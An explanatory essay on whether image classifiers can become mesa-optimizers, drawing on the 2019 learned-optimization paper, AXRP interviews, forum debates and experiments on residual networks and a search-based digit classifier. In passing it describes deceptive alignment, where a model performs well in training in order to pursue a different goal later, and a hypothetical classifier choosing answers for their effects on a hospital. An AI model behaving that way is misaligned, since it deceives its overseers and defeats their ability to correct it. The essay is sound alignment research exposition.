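# Is image classification safe from mesa-optimization? How it differs from sequential decision-making

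## The question and the ideas it rests on

Training a machine learning model can produce one that itself runs an optimization process, which is called mesa-optimization. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* and warned that such a model could pursue an objective its designers never chose. They concentrated on reinforcement learning, where a model acts step by step in an environment. Many machine learning systems have a much narrower job. An image classifier, for instance, assigns a picture a probability for each of a fixed set of labels, such as "cat" or "truck". If developers trained only systems like that, they might avoid mesa-optimization.

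In 2021, Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, asked Evan Hubinger, the paper's first author, whether it would be fine to avoid reinforcement learning and do only image classification. Hubinger treated this as two questions, one about the training method and one about the environment.

He thought reinforcement learning was more likely to produce mesa-optimizers, because a model that acts over several steps can gain from making a plan and carrying it out. Image classifiers are trained by supervised learning, in which a model learns from inputs paired with correct answers. He thought mesa-optimization was "probably less likely" there, but he did not think it "impossible or even unlikely".

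He found the environment simpler to reason about. He argued that complex, general environments that call for general problem-solving favour mesa-optimization because of compression. A rule that lists the right response to every situation gets very long as the number of situations grows, whereas a short search procedure can work out each response when it is needed.

Hubinger's example of supervised learning was a language model, which predicts the text that follows a prompt. Such a model might manage with rules of thumb about grammar and style, but it might do better by generating several continuations and evaluating them. He never returned to image classifiers. They are trained the same way as his language model, but sorting pictures into fixed categories seems to require far less general problem-solving, so the two parts of his answer suggest different conclusions about them. His answer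 was also a judgement rather than a measurement. Asked in the same interview how often trained networks are mesa-optimizers, he said he had no idea, and guessed that most systems at the time were not.

### How classifiers and reinforcement learners train

The training of a classifier starts with a collection of images, each with its correct label. The network receives an image and outputs a probability for every label. A loss function then scores the output against the correct label. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) gives the usual choice, the cross-entropy loss:

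$$\mathcal{L}_{CE} = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} \mathbb{I}(y=c)\,\log \hat{p}_c$$

Here C is the number of labels, y is the correct label, and p̂_c is the probability the network gives label c. The indicator 𝕀 is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, so only the correct label's term remains, and the loss is minus the logarithm of that label's probability. If the picture shows a cat, the loss is about 1.61 when the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.2 and about 0.51 when it gives 0.6.

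The backpropagation algorithm calculates how a small change in each of the network's parameters would alter the loss. Gradient descent then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Over many images, this reduces the average loss on the training data. The image and its label determine the loss and its gradient, and the network's answer does not affect which image comes next. The textbook version of this set-up assumes independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) data, meaning examples drawn separately from one unchanging distribution.

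*Reinforcement Learning-Guided Graph Transformations for SpTRSV Optimization* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a loop in which an agent observes the current state of its environment, selects an action according to its policy, and receives a reward that rates the action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the loop repeats until some condition ends the episode. The goal of training is to find a policy with the highest expected total reward over the episode.

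In a maze, the state might be the agent's position, the action a step in some direction, and the reward a single point for reaching the exit. Nobody gives the agent the correct steps, so it has to find a good route by trial and error. A step away from the exit can be the right one if the corridor later loops back. The value of an action therefore depends on what happens afterwards, unlike the correctness of an image label.

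*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls supervised learning and reinforcement learning complementary but fundamentally different, and notes that large general-purpose models are often trained with supervised learning on human data and later with reinforcement learning. Supervised learning may therefore be only part of such a model's training, whereas a plain image classifier is trained entirely that way.

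### Base optimizers, mesa-optimizers and their objectives

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function that it explicitly represents inside itself. Gradient descent fits the definition, since it searches through possible parameter settings for those with a low loss. They call it the *base optimizer*, and they call the loss or reward that guides it the *base objective*.

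The trained model may or may not be an optimizer too. If so, it is a *mesa-optimizer*, and its *mesa-objective* is the criterion it uses to choose among possible outputs. Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever internal criterion the base optimizer found that led to good performance in training. The prefix comes from a Greek word for "below" and is the counterpart of "meta". The LessWrong entry *mesa optimization* notes that earlier writers used "optimization daemons" for much the same idea.

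A neural network can run an explicit search as part of computing its output. TreeQN, a reinforcement learning agent that the 2019 paper cites, does this by predicting future states of its environment and running a tree search over them. TreeQN's designers built that search in, whereas a mesa-optimizer would be a network in which gradient descent had produced a similar search without anyone designing it.

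A toy example from the paper shows how the mesa-objective can differ from the base objective. Suppose an agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The base objective gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. An agent whose internal search aimed to reach something red would earn the same reward throughout training as one that aimed to reach a door. In a maze with blue doors and scattered red objects, it might navigate skilfully to the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues call this *pseudo-alignment*, meaning that the mesa-objective matches the base objective on the training data but not on all other data.

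The 2019 paper also compares training with biological evolution. So does *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, which likens gradient descent to a process that starts with something semi-random and selects what succeeds. Evolution selected for reproductive fitness and produced humans, who search for ways to get what they want and sometimes don't want children. It also produced plants, which, according to the paper, only carry out heuristics that evolution selected in advance. So a single base optimizer can produce both organisms that search and organisms that don't. The paper offers this only as an analogy, and in the interview Hubinger warned against relying on it too heavily.

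The paper uses image classifiers as an example of systems that are optimized but generally do not perform optimization themselves. Hubinger and colleagues begin with a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle because a person searched for a design that would do so, although the cap itself does not search for anything. Similarly, they write, training optimizes image-classifying networks for low error, but the networks "are not, in general, themselves performing optimization".

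That sentence is weaker evidence than it may look, because it illustrates a definition and the paper gives no experiment or argument for it. The words "in general" leave room for exceptions, and a footnote in the same section says that optimization might in principle arise in any sufficiently expressive learned system. The paper defines an optimizer by its internal structure, so an error rate cannot show whether a classifier is an optimizer. Researchers also disagree about how literally to take the word "search".

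An early commenter on the online version of the paper objected that it seemed to have passed over supervised learning. The commenter argued that a predictor trained by supervised learning on sufficiently diverse data could also become a mesa-optimizer, and that people building such systems might overlook this because it seems counterintuitive. The diversity condition matters for image classifiers, whose data may vary enormously in appearance while the task stays the same.

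### Differences that usually occur together

Image classification and reinforcement learning differ in several ways at once, so we cannot tell from an overall comparison which difference affects the chance of mesa-optimization.

| Feature | Typical image classification | Typical reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Number of outputs | One answer per image | A series of actions per episode |
| Effect on later inputs | None | Each action can change the next state |
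| What the right answer depends on | The image in front of the model | Often on events many steps later |
| Memory between steps | None; every image is a fresh start | Present in some designs |
| Variety of tasks | One task with a fixed set of labels | Anything from one game to many different environments |

Reinforcement learning and long-term planning are separate features, so avoiding one is not the same as avoiding the other. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* treats classification as single-step reinforcement learning, where the image is the state and the predicted label is the action. The training signal changes, but the model still gives one answer per image and has no later steps to plan for.

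A chess network that picks a move in a single forward pass (one run from input to output) produces one answer, as a classifier does, but whether the move is good depends on what both players do next. A language model learns from fixed text, so its predictions during training do not change what it reads, though that text may contain thousands of different tasks. When the model generates text, each word it produces becomes part of its next input.

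Such mixed cases make the question testable. If a network that gives only one output turns out to search internally, then having a single output cannot be what keeps classifiers from searching. If researchers find no search, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may search in a way they cannot yet recognize.

The sequential features also don't guarantee a mesa-optimizer, even when they are all present. On AXRP, Hubinger discussed OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level. Dota is highly sequential, with long matches in which early choices shape later ones. Yet he guessed that the agents consisted mostly of heuristics, with little internal search and no very coherent mesa-objective. He acknowledged that he was speculating about the internals, but his guess shows that he did not expect mesa-optimization everywhere in reinforcement learning,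 even though he expected more of it there.

### Three meanings of "safe"

Filan's "would that be fine?" can stand for at least three questions about a trained classifier:

1. Does the model contain an optimizer?
2. If it does, is the optimizer's objective the wrong one?
3. Could the model do harm?

Good test results do not show whether the model contains an optimizer, because that depends on its internal computation. Hubinger made the general point in the interview that one model might search for outputs that meet an objective while another applies heuristics, and the two could behave identically on all the training data but generalize very differently to new data.

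Whether an optimizer is a concern depends on its objective. A classifier might conceivably compare candidate labels internally and choose the one that best fits the picture, which is what its designers wanted. The worry is pseudo-alignment, as with the red doors. Its most serious form is deceptive alignment, where a model performs well in training only as a means to a different goal that it will pursue later.

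The harm a misaligned optimizer could do depends on what it searches over and what people connect to its outputs. Hubinger and colleagues single out optimizers whose objectives and search procedures generalize to the real world. A procedure that could only rank a thousand labels for one picture would be far from that, even if it ranked them by the wrong criterion.

Harm also does not require an optimizer. A hospital classifier might learn to recognize which scanner took an image, because in the training data the sicker patients went to one particular machine. It could then misdiagnose people at another hospital without performing any internal search. Vlad Mikulik, a co-author of the 2019 paper, cautions in his collected forum comments, *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*, that a failure of inner alignment, in which a model ends up with a different objective from its base objective,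 does not necessarily involve a mesa-optimizer. He agreed with critics that describing the problem as mesa-optimization requires assumptions beyond the practical worry that a model may generalize in a harmful way.

In the same discussion Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, laid out three versions of that worry. In the broadest, a model generalizes badly in some arbitrary way. In the narrowest, it contains an explicit search algorithm, world model and utility function. In the intermediate version, it behaves as if it had the wrong goal, however it works inside. Shah worried about this intermediate version, and thought that the 2019 paper had left most readers worried about explicit search instead.

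## What would count as an optimizer inside an image classifier

Shah's narrowest worry was about a model that contains an explicit search algorithm. Whether an image classifier could contain one depends on what counts as search, which researchers have not settled. Hubinger and colleagues concede that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition. They add that this, along with researchers' limited ability to interpret trained networks, would make it hard to tell whether a given model is a mesa-optimizer.

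### The conditions in the 2019 definition

Their own definition breaks down into three conditions for an optimizer, and a mesa-optimizer has to meet a fourth:

1. a space of candidates
2. an objective represented inside the system
3. a search for candidates that score high on it
4. an origin in training, not in code that programmers wrote

An ordinary classifier meets the definition's requirement for a set of candidates, because its labels are possible outputs. The candidates could also be internal to the network, such as rival interpretations of a picture (a striped cat, or a plain cat behind a fence). These would qualify too, since the definition's list of candidates ends with "or similar".

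The objective is harder to check. On AXRP, Filan described a badly written maze program with a variable called "my_utility", which stood for the longest path, and a function called "my_maximizer", which actually minimized, so the program found the shortest path. Hubinger answered that the program's real objective is the negative of the one the names suggest. The objective is therefore whatever quantity governs the choice, regardless of its label. A trained classifier has no variable names, only parameters. To show that it has an objective, a researcher would have to find a quantity inside it that rates candidates, and then show that changing this quantity changes which candidate wins.

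Search requires the model to consider more than one candidate and choose among them by score. A network that has learned "pointed ears and whiskers mean cat" maps features directly to a label. It would be searching if it instead predicted the snout shape for both "cat" and "fox" and chose the label whose prediction better matched the image.

Because training must produce the search, TreeQN's built-in tree search does not count. Neither do Universal Planning Networks, another example in the 2019 paper, because their designers built in the gradient descent that the networks use to plan. Hubinger and colleagues cite other research in which recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, learned optimization algorithms during training. They infer that a sufficiently expressive network could learn an entire planner of this kind. They also describe an intermediate case called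 hard-coded optimization, where programmers supply the search and the trained model supplies the objective.

Filan suggested in the interview that a definition based on behaviour might be easier to work with, since gradient descent mostly selects on behaviour. Hubinger agreed that it does, but said that inductive biases determine which model we get. These biases are the tendency of training to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, and he argued that we can only understand them by looking at a model's internals. To estimate how often training produces optimizers, we would need to know what one looks like inside.

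A definition based on internals could still pick out the wrong systems. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say they are ultimately worried about optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search gives a model enough structure to have a coherent objective, but admit it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

### Definitions based on behaviour

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Filan argues against a common kind of behavioural definition, under which a system optimizes an objective to the extent that the objective reaches much higher values than it would if the system did not exist or did something random. A bottle cap meets this definition because far more water stays in the bottle with the cap than without it. Filan did not find this example completely convincing, since some definitions exclude anything that is simpler to describe as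 a rigid object, so he added a more complicated example, his liver. Without it he could not earn money and his bank balance would be much lower, but it seems wrong to say that his liver is optimizing his bank balance.

The same definition would make every accurate classifier an optimizer. If we replace a 99% accurate digit classifier with random guessing, accuracy drops to about 10%, whether or not the classifier searches.

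The definition can also miss real optimizers, as Filan later argued in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. He borrowed the idea from a thought experiment about moral responsibility, in which a person acts freely but would have ended up doing the same thing anyway. Suppose a program searches for the shortest route, and an identical backup starts whenever the program is missing. Removing the program would not change the result, so the definition misses it even though it does search.

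Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* offers a more demanding behavioural test. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states toward a small set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. One example is a program that calculates the square root of 2 by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². From a first guess of 1, where the slope is −4, a step size of 0.001 takes the estimate to 1.004, and further steps bring it toward 1.414. If someone pauses the program and changes the estimate to 3, where the slope is 84, the next step gives 2.916 and the estimate starts moving back down. Most programs would crash or return a wrong answer after such interference.

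The bottle cap fails Flint's test because a water molecule that someone moves outside the bottle does not tend to return. Flint also says that a face-identification system is not an optimizing system if it works by evaluating a feed-forward network, which runs each layer once in a fixed order. Standard image classifiers work this way. However, Flint reports no experiment on such a network and treats robustness to disturbance as a matter of degree. A researcher could test a classifier by overwriting its activations halfway through and checking whether the later layers bring it back toward the same result.

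Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control*, a response to the 2019 work, divides optimization into two types. A selection process can try any candidate, gets feedback on how good each one is, and is judged only on its final choice. A control process takes a single path through the world, and each decision affects what it can do next. Demski's example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which may steer by formula without comparing alternative routes. A chess program is a controller with selection inside it, because every move in the game counts and the program chooses each move by examining many possibilities.

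The 2019 definition covers only selection. Demski did not call this a mistake, but thought that things start to look like agents before they contain an explicit search, and that a controller without one might still be severely misaligned. A classifier labelling unrelated images has much less scope for control in Demski's sense than an agent in a sequential task, because it isn't steering anything through the world. If we count only explicit searches, we may therefore understate how much safer classification is.

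### Picking the highest of 1,000 scores

A standard classifier with 1,000 labels ends with a layer that computes a score for each label. Let h be the list of numbers that represents the image at that point in the network. The score for label c is

$$s_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c,$$

where training has set the weights w_c and the constant b_c separately for each label. A function called softmax converts the scores to probabilities, and the program reports the label with the highest one.

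Read literally, a classifier that scores 1,000 candidate labels and picks the best one is doing a search. Demski's account of selection can also include it. In that account, the most basic form of selection is a filter that accepts some items and rejects others, and at one extreme, evaluation takes so little computation that a process can check every option and output the best.

But programmers wrote the final comparison, and training does not use it, since gradient descent can lower the cross-entropy loss without selecting a label. If a developer deleted the comparison and showed users all 1,000 probabilities, the trained model would be the same. The comparison also only selects the highest probability after the network has done the difficult part, which is computing what the picture probably shows.

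Calling this search would also make the concept nearly meaningless, because any device that reports the largest of several numbers would qualify, including a thermometer display that shows the warmest room in a house. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a similar problem with objectives. We can always say that a bottle cap has the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, which it achieves perfectly, but this is neither interesting nor useful.

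Because the weights behind the scores are learned, one could describe the whole process as a very weak form of hard-coded optimization, with a learned objective and a single round of built-in selection. Whether we accept that description matters little. The important question is whether the network does any searching while computing h, and the final comparison of scores is no evidence about that.

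### A digit classifier that does search

At least one image classifier clearly runs a search each time it labels a picture. Schott, Rauber and colleagues describe it in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018). They built it to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images, and to resist adversarial attacks, which are slight changes to an image that make a network give the wrong answer.

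Instead of training a single network to go from image to label, they trained a separate generative model for each of the ten digits. Each model can draw many versions of its own digit, and a short list of numbers called a latent code determines which version it draws. To classify an image, the program looks for the code that makes each model's drawing match the image as closely as possible, and then compares the ten best matches. For digit y, the quality of the best match is

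$$\ell_y^*(x) = \max_z \left[ -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert G_y(z) - x \rVert^2 - D_{KL}(z) \right] + C.$$

Here x is the image, z is a latent code, and G_y(z) is the image that the model for digit y generates from that code. The first term penalizes differences between x and G_y(z), and σ sets how heavily. D_KL(z) penalizes codes that are unusual for the model, and C is a constant. The expression is a version of the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a lower limit on how probable the image is under that digit's model.

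For each of the ten digits, the classifier tries 8,000 random codes and improves the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent, for a total of 80,000 random codes and 500 gradient steps per image. It searches over candidates using a numerical objective, so it clearly meets the conditions for an optimizer.

A reader of the online version of the 2019 paper cited a classifier that fits this description and called it a mesa-optimizer. The reader considered its results better and far more human-like than an ordinary classifier's, and expected that future machine learning systems would "approach 100% mesa-optimizers". Another reader disagreed for two reasons:

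- A mesa-optimizer would run once on each input, whereas this model runs ten separate optimizations to classify one digit.
- The base objective is to match images with the right labels, whereas each of the ten optimizations maximizes an ELBO for one particular digit. That is a different type of objective, and it does not agree with the base objective on the training data.

The second reader did expect mesa-optimization to be common, but did not accept this model as evidence for it.

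The objection about the number of optimizations is not very strong. The 2019 definition does not limit how many searches a model may run, and the ten searches can be redescribed as one. The program reports the digit with the highest value of ℓ*, so in effect it searches for the combination of digit and code that best explains the image. Hubinger and colleagues also use "mesa-optimizer" for a whole network that implements an optimization process, not a subagent inside it, which is a reason to assess the classifier as a whole.

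Considering the whole classifier also weakens the objection about types. The score for a pair still depends on a code, but once the program has found the best code for each digit, it has one score for each possible label. These scores are the right type of objective for a classifier, and they usually favour the correct label. Schott and colleagues also trained each generative model only on images of its own digit, to maximize the ELBO, and not to label images correctly, as the reply assumes. Training and the later search therefore maximize nearly the same quantity, although training adjusts the model's parameters and the search adjusts the code.

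The best reason to deny that the classifier is a mesa-optimizer is that people wrote the search. While the generative models were being trained, a second network, called an encoder, predicted a suitable code for each image in one pass. Schott and colleagues replaced the encoder with an explicit search only for testing, because the encoder was vulnerable to attack. In the terms of the 2019 paper, the search is hard-coded optimization. It shows that search can be a workable way to classify images, but not that gradient descent would discover it.

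The results also don't show that searching is generally better. On unaltered test images, the searching classifier was right 99.0% of the time and a convolutional network, the usual type for images, 99.1%. When attackers could change an image by a total distance of up to 1.5, the searching classifier kept 80% accuracy, compared with 8% for the convolutional network and 35% for the best earlier defence. When attackers could instead change every pixel by up to 0.3, the searching classifier's accuracy fell to 8%, while the earlier defence kept 88%. A variant of the searching classifier that first turned every pixel black or white reached 77%. The claim that the model is more human-like has better support, because Schott and colleagues found that the altered images that fooled it often looked ambiguous to people as well.

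The approach also had trouble beyond digits, reaching only 54% accuracy in a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019) warns that models of this kind can behave very differently on MNIST and on more challenging data such as CIFAR-10, so success on MNIST may often not carry over. The same procedure would also take more computation with more labels. With 1,000 labels, it would need 8 million random codes for every image.

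### Residual networks and gradual refinement

The search in the digit classifier was built in, so a more relevant case would be a standard classifier that gradient descent had taught to do something similar. Residual networks come closest. In most older networks, each layer replaces the previous layer's representation of the image with a new one. In a residual network, each block of layers adds a correction to it:

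$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(h_i)$$

Here h_i is the representation that enters block i, and F_i(h_i) is the correction. If the corrections are small, the network may be improving an estimate step by step, much as gradient descent does.

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, made this idea precise. When corrections are small, the loss at the end of a network with n blocks is approximately

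$$\mathcal{L}(h_n) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{j=i}^{n-1} F_j(h_j) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_j)}{\partial h_j}.$$

Each term in the sum multiplies a block's correction by the gradient of the loss, which points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. Training lowers the total, so it pushes each term toward negative values. A negative term means the block moves the representation in a direction that reduces the loss.

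In four residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, the average cosine of the angle between a block's correction and the gradient was negative for every block, and more strongly so for later ones. A cosine of −1 would mean that a block moves straight down the gradient, and 0 would mean that its direction is unrelated to the gradient. In ResNet-110, the value for the last block was around −0.1.

That corresponds to an angle of about 96 degrees, only slightly past a right angle, so the block does not closely follow the path of steepest descent. The angle is still very unlikely to be due to chance, because the representation there has 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero.

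Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that the early blocks build a representation and the later ones refine it. In two of the networks, the first few blocks changed the representation drastically, and removing the first one made accuracy collapse. Removing a later block usually made little difference. The refinement mostly affected borderline images, where changing the probability by less than 10 percentage points would flip the answer between right and wrong.

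A true iterative procedure should also work when it repeats the same step, so the researchers ran the last block of ResNet-110 another 20 times. The network's internal values grew out of control, so they scaled down the block's output. Accuracy on borderline test images then rose from 43% to 53%, but there were only 51 such images on average, so the gain was about five correct answers. The loss fell from 0.0012 to 0.001 on the training images but rose on the test images.

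They also trained versions in which many of the later blocks shared the same parameters, as the steps of a single repeated algorithm would. With sharing alone, the network did worse on new images than a 38-layer network with about as many parameters. Giving each repetition its own normalization settings solved most of the problem. Test error fell to 6.62%, compared with 6.99% for the 38-layer network and 6.13% for the full ResNet-110, which has about three times as many parameters. The later blocks therefore do similar work but are not naturally interchangeable copies of one step.

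This refinement emerged in training, so it is more relevant to mesa-optimization than the hand-written search in the digit classifier, but it is much weaker evidence of an optimizer. The researchers calculated the gradient using the correct label, which the network does not have when it classifies a new image. So the blocks cannot be computing this loss and following its gradient. They apply corrections that usually helped on the training images. The measurements don't show that the network represents an objective or compares alternatives.

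The negative cosines are also close to what we should expect from any working residual network. If a network makes many small changes and the loss ends up lower, the changes must on the whole point toward lower loss. A stack of learned rules of thumb, each fixing a common error, would produce the same pattern. In Demski's terms, the network resembles the missile more than a selection process, because it follows a single path and adjusts course without trying others.

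### White-box transformers

Researchers have to infer from measurements what the layers of a residual network are doing. In the CRATE architecture, by contrast, the designers derived each layer as a step in an optimization they can write down. CRATE can classify images and is a variant of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

According to a reader's comment on the essay *Safety Data Sheets for Optimization Processes*, the central claim of the CRATE paper, *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, is that training its architecture to an optimum with gradient descent produces a model that is itself an optimization process. Each layer is said to be one iteration of this process, which alternates between different kinds of step to improve a known measure from information theory. The commenter called the result a mesa-optimizer and thought that, if the claims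 were true, researchers could work out mathematically what the model was optimizing. The commenter reported the claims without independently checking them, and asked whether anyone with the right skills was examining the paper.

If the claim is right, CRATE has an explicit objective, which nobody has demonstrated in ordinary residual networks. But its designers chose that objective and built the layers to optimize it, and training sets the parameters within that design. CRATE is therefore closer to hard-coded optimization than to mesa-optimization. A hidden goal is also less of a worry, because the objective is known in advance.

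A layer derived as an optimization step may not still work as one after training. Gradient descent changes the parameters to improve performance on the training task, and it might do so by using the layer for something its designers did not intend. To check, researchers would have to measure the objective after every layer of a trained model and see whether it improves. Even if it did, the layers would be optimizing an internal representation of the image, which is very different from choosing an action to bring about some result.

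### What the optimization is about

These cases differ in what the process improves or chooses, and by what standard. Three possibilities are worth keeping apart:

| Process | What it changes or compares | Standard | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refining a representation | Internal descriptions of the image | How accurate, compact or useful the description is | Later blocks of a residual network |
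| Selecting an output by its score | Possible answers | How well each answer fits the image | The digit classifier's choice among ten digits |
| Selecting an output by its effects | Possible answers or actions | What would happen in the world afterwards | A route planner comparing arrival times |

A model can combine refinement and selection. The digit classifier refines a latent code for each digit, then selects a digit by its score. Refinement can also happen without search, as it does in the residual networks.

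A medical classifier selects by score if it compares "pneumonia" with "healthy" and reports whichever fits the X-ray better. If its standard of fit is wrong, for example because it relies on marks left by a particular scanner, a more thorough search will only make its mistakes more consistent. The classifier would be selecting by effects if it reported "healthy" because that answer would lead the hospital to order fewer scans. To do this, it would need some internal model of what the hospital does with its answers. Demski makes the related point that a controller with a search inside typically uses a model of its environment to look for actions that achieve its goals.

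An image classifier's possible answers are also limited by design to a fixed set of labels. *Safety Data Sheets for Optimization Processes* recommends a similar restriction, limiting the candidates before an optimization starts so that a thermostat, for instance, never has to evaluate and reject the option of lighting a small fire.

The 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer does not distinguish between choosing options for their score and choosing them for their effects on the world. A classifier that had learned to compare labels by how well they fit a picture would therefore fully meet the definition, even if it represented nothing beyond the picture.

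## How far classifying images rewards internal search

A classifier that compared labels internally would meet the 2019 definition, but gradient descent is unlikely to produce one unless searching improves performance or makes the model simpler. Hubinger and colleagues expected this to depend on the task. For example, simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a player that searched would gain nothing. They also built a small mathematical model of when the benefits of search outweigh its drawbacks.

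### Dividing the work between training and the trained model

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits. One bit is enough to halve a set of candidates, so ten bits can narrow 1,024 candidates down to one. They hypothesize that any given level of performance requires some minimum number of bits. Training can supply these bits in advance by tuning heuristics into the parameters, or the trained model can supply them by searching each time it receives an input.

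The model has four quantities:

- *P* is the total optimization, in bits, that the base optimizer can apply. It should be roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- *N* is the number of instances in the task. The model assumes that each instance needs a completely distinct policy, meaning a rule for what to do.
- *x* is the number of bits of optimization that the trained model performs on each instance.
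- *f(x)* is how much of P training must spend to find a model that can do x bits of search.

After paying f(x), training has P − f(x) bits left for tuning heuristics. Since no heuristic helps with more than one instance, it has to divide these bits among all N of them. The trained model, on the other hand, can aim all x bits of its search at whichever instance it currently faces. The model assumes that training settles on the x that gives each instance the most optimization in total:

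$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[ \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x \right]$$

Here "arg max" means the value of x that maximizes the expression in brackets. Training cannot use more than it has, so f(x) cannot exceed P. The trained model's limited computing power also caps x.

Suppose every bit of search costs training a fixed c bits, so that f(x) = cx. The expression in brackets then becomes

$$\frac{P}{N} + x\left(1 - \frac{c}{N}\right).$$

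If N is smaller than c, each bit of search lowers the total, and the best choice is no search at all. If N is larger than c, each bit raises the total, and training should buy as much search as it can afford, which is P/c bits. With P = 1,000,000 and c = 1,000, the most it can afford is 1,000 bits:

| Instances (N) | Bits per instance without search | Bits per instance with full search |
|---|---|---|
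| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 1,000 |

Heuristics supply ten times as much optimization as search when there are 100 instances, but with 100,000, training has to divide its tuning among so many that search supplies a hundred times as much as heuristics.

The crudest kind of search, which generates random candidates and keeps the best, needs about 2ˣ candidates to supply x bits, so a thousand bits would take about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates. The digit classifier's 8,000 random codes for each digit amount to about 13 bits. If a network could manage only 20 bits, search would still help whenever N exceeded 1,000, but the benefit could be slight. With 2,000 instances, search would raise the total per instance from 500 bits to 510.

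The formula also assumes that training can reach the best x, but gradient descent may not be able to. It changes the parameters a little at a time, so it can miss an excellent algorithm if all similar algorithms perform badly. Hubinger and colleagues call this the problem of reachability, and point out that a large part of an optimization algorithm may have to be in place before it helps at all. Suppose that in the example training had to use 200,000 bits before the first bit of search became available. Full search would then supply 800 bits, and N would have to exceed 1,250 to justify it. Even then, gradient descent might never reach full search, because the first 200,000 bits would bring no improvement for it to follow.

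Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues also presented the model in an online post, *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, where a reader asked how many times gradient descent can be said to halve the space it searches. One suggested answer was to take the fraction of all parameter settings that achieve a loss at least as low as the trained network's. If one setting in a million did as well, training would have halved the space about 20 times, which is 20 bits. The person who suggested this admitted that the sizes of such infinite spaces are not properly defined. P is therefore hard to measure for a real network, and we can use the model to predict the direction of variety's effect but not whether a particular classifier is past the threshold. Hubinger and colleagues describe it as a toy model with many questionable assumptions.

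### Counting the instances in a set of photographs

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, can take 2^1,204,224 forms. If each form were a separate instance, N would be that large, and the model would strongly predict search.

But N counts instances that need completely distinct policies. Two photographs of a cat taken a second apart may differ in most of their pixels, but the same rule can recognize the cat in both. We could instead count labels. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 in its usual version. Even that is probably too many, because detectors for fur, eyes or wheels can each help with dozens of labels.

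Sharing of this kind changes the arithmetic considerably. In the example with 100,000 instances, suppose 1% of the tuning helped with every instance and the rest was divided among them as before. Each instance would get 10,000 bits from the shared part and about 10 from the remainder, while full search would still supply only 1,000. This calculation overstates the case for heuristics, because shared tuning must eventually stop yielding improvements, but it shows how heavily the original result depends on instances having nothing in common.

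A reader of the post made a similar objection, citing GPT-2, an early language model that did well on many tasks with the same policy of predicting text. When tasks overlap like this, adding more of them makes general training done in advance more useful, which is the opposite of what the toy model predicts. The reader was not completely sure of this, but it applies well to photographs, where a good detector for edges or textures is useful almost everywhere.

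Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that N is vague. One environment might always have the same high-level features but random low-level ones, while another might have two categories of instance that are each broadly uniform but differ from one another. They say it is unclear which has the larger N, and suggest imagining that diversity changes at one level while staying constant at the others. Photographs vary greatly in their pixels but much less in what a classifier has to do with them. The second kind of diversity is the one that matters for search, so endless variation in appearance is weak evidence that a classifier would benefit from search.

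### The cost of finding a search procedure

The toy model also assumes that f(x) does not depend on the environment, on the grounds that optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same wherever it is applied. One reader of the post called this "blatantly false" for anything except an idealized, fully general optimizer. A practical optimizer needs knowledge of its domain built in, or it will repeat work that training has already done.

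The reader's examples came from computer science. Finding the longest path through a network of points is very hard in general, but it becomes easy if every connection runs one way and no route loops back. A fast procedure for the easy case exploits that structure, so it doesn't help in the general case. One of the 2019 authors replied that the cost only has to be relatively independent of the environment, and expected environments to differ mainly in how much optimization they need. The reader had the opposite intuition "quite strongly", and the exchange ended there.

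The reader's view looks more convincing for images. Schott and colleagues had to train the digit classifier's generative models before it could search, and a similar approach struggled with small colour photographs. The search procedure was standard, and most of the difficulty was in learning what things look like.

Another comment on the post helps explain why, arguing that search generalizes well only when a system can accurately work out what options it has, what each would lead to, and how good the results would be. A classifier knows its options, since they are its labels, and has no consequences to predict. It only has to judge how well each label fits the picture. A network that can do this accurately has little left to search for, because choosing the label with the best fit is trivial.

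Search might still help a network judge what an image shows. If the image contains a blurry shape behind a fence, the network could compare several complete interpretations to see which accounts for the most of the picture. Whether this would be worth the extra computation depends on how well simpler methods work.

### Heuristics and the hashing game

In the same discussion, a critic of the model claimed that heuristics alone could reach any level of performance, given a large enough network and enough training. One author thought that in a sufficiently diverse environment, heuristics can do well, but adding optimization does better, and adding more improves performance further.

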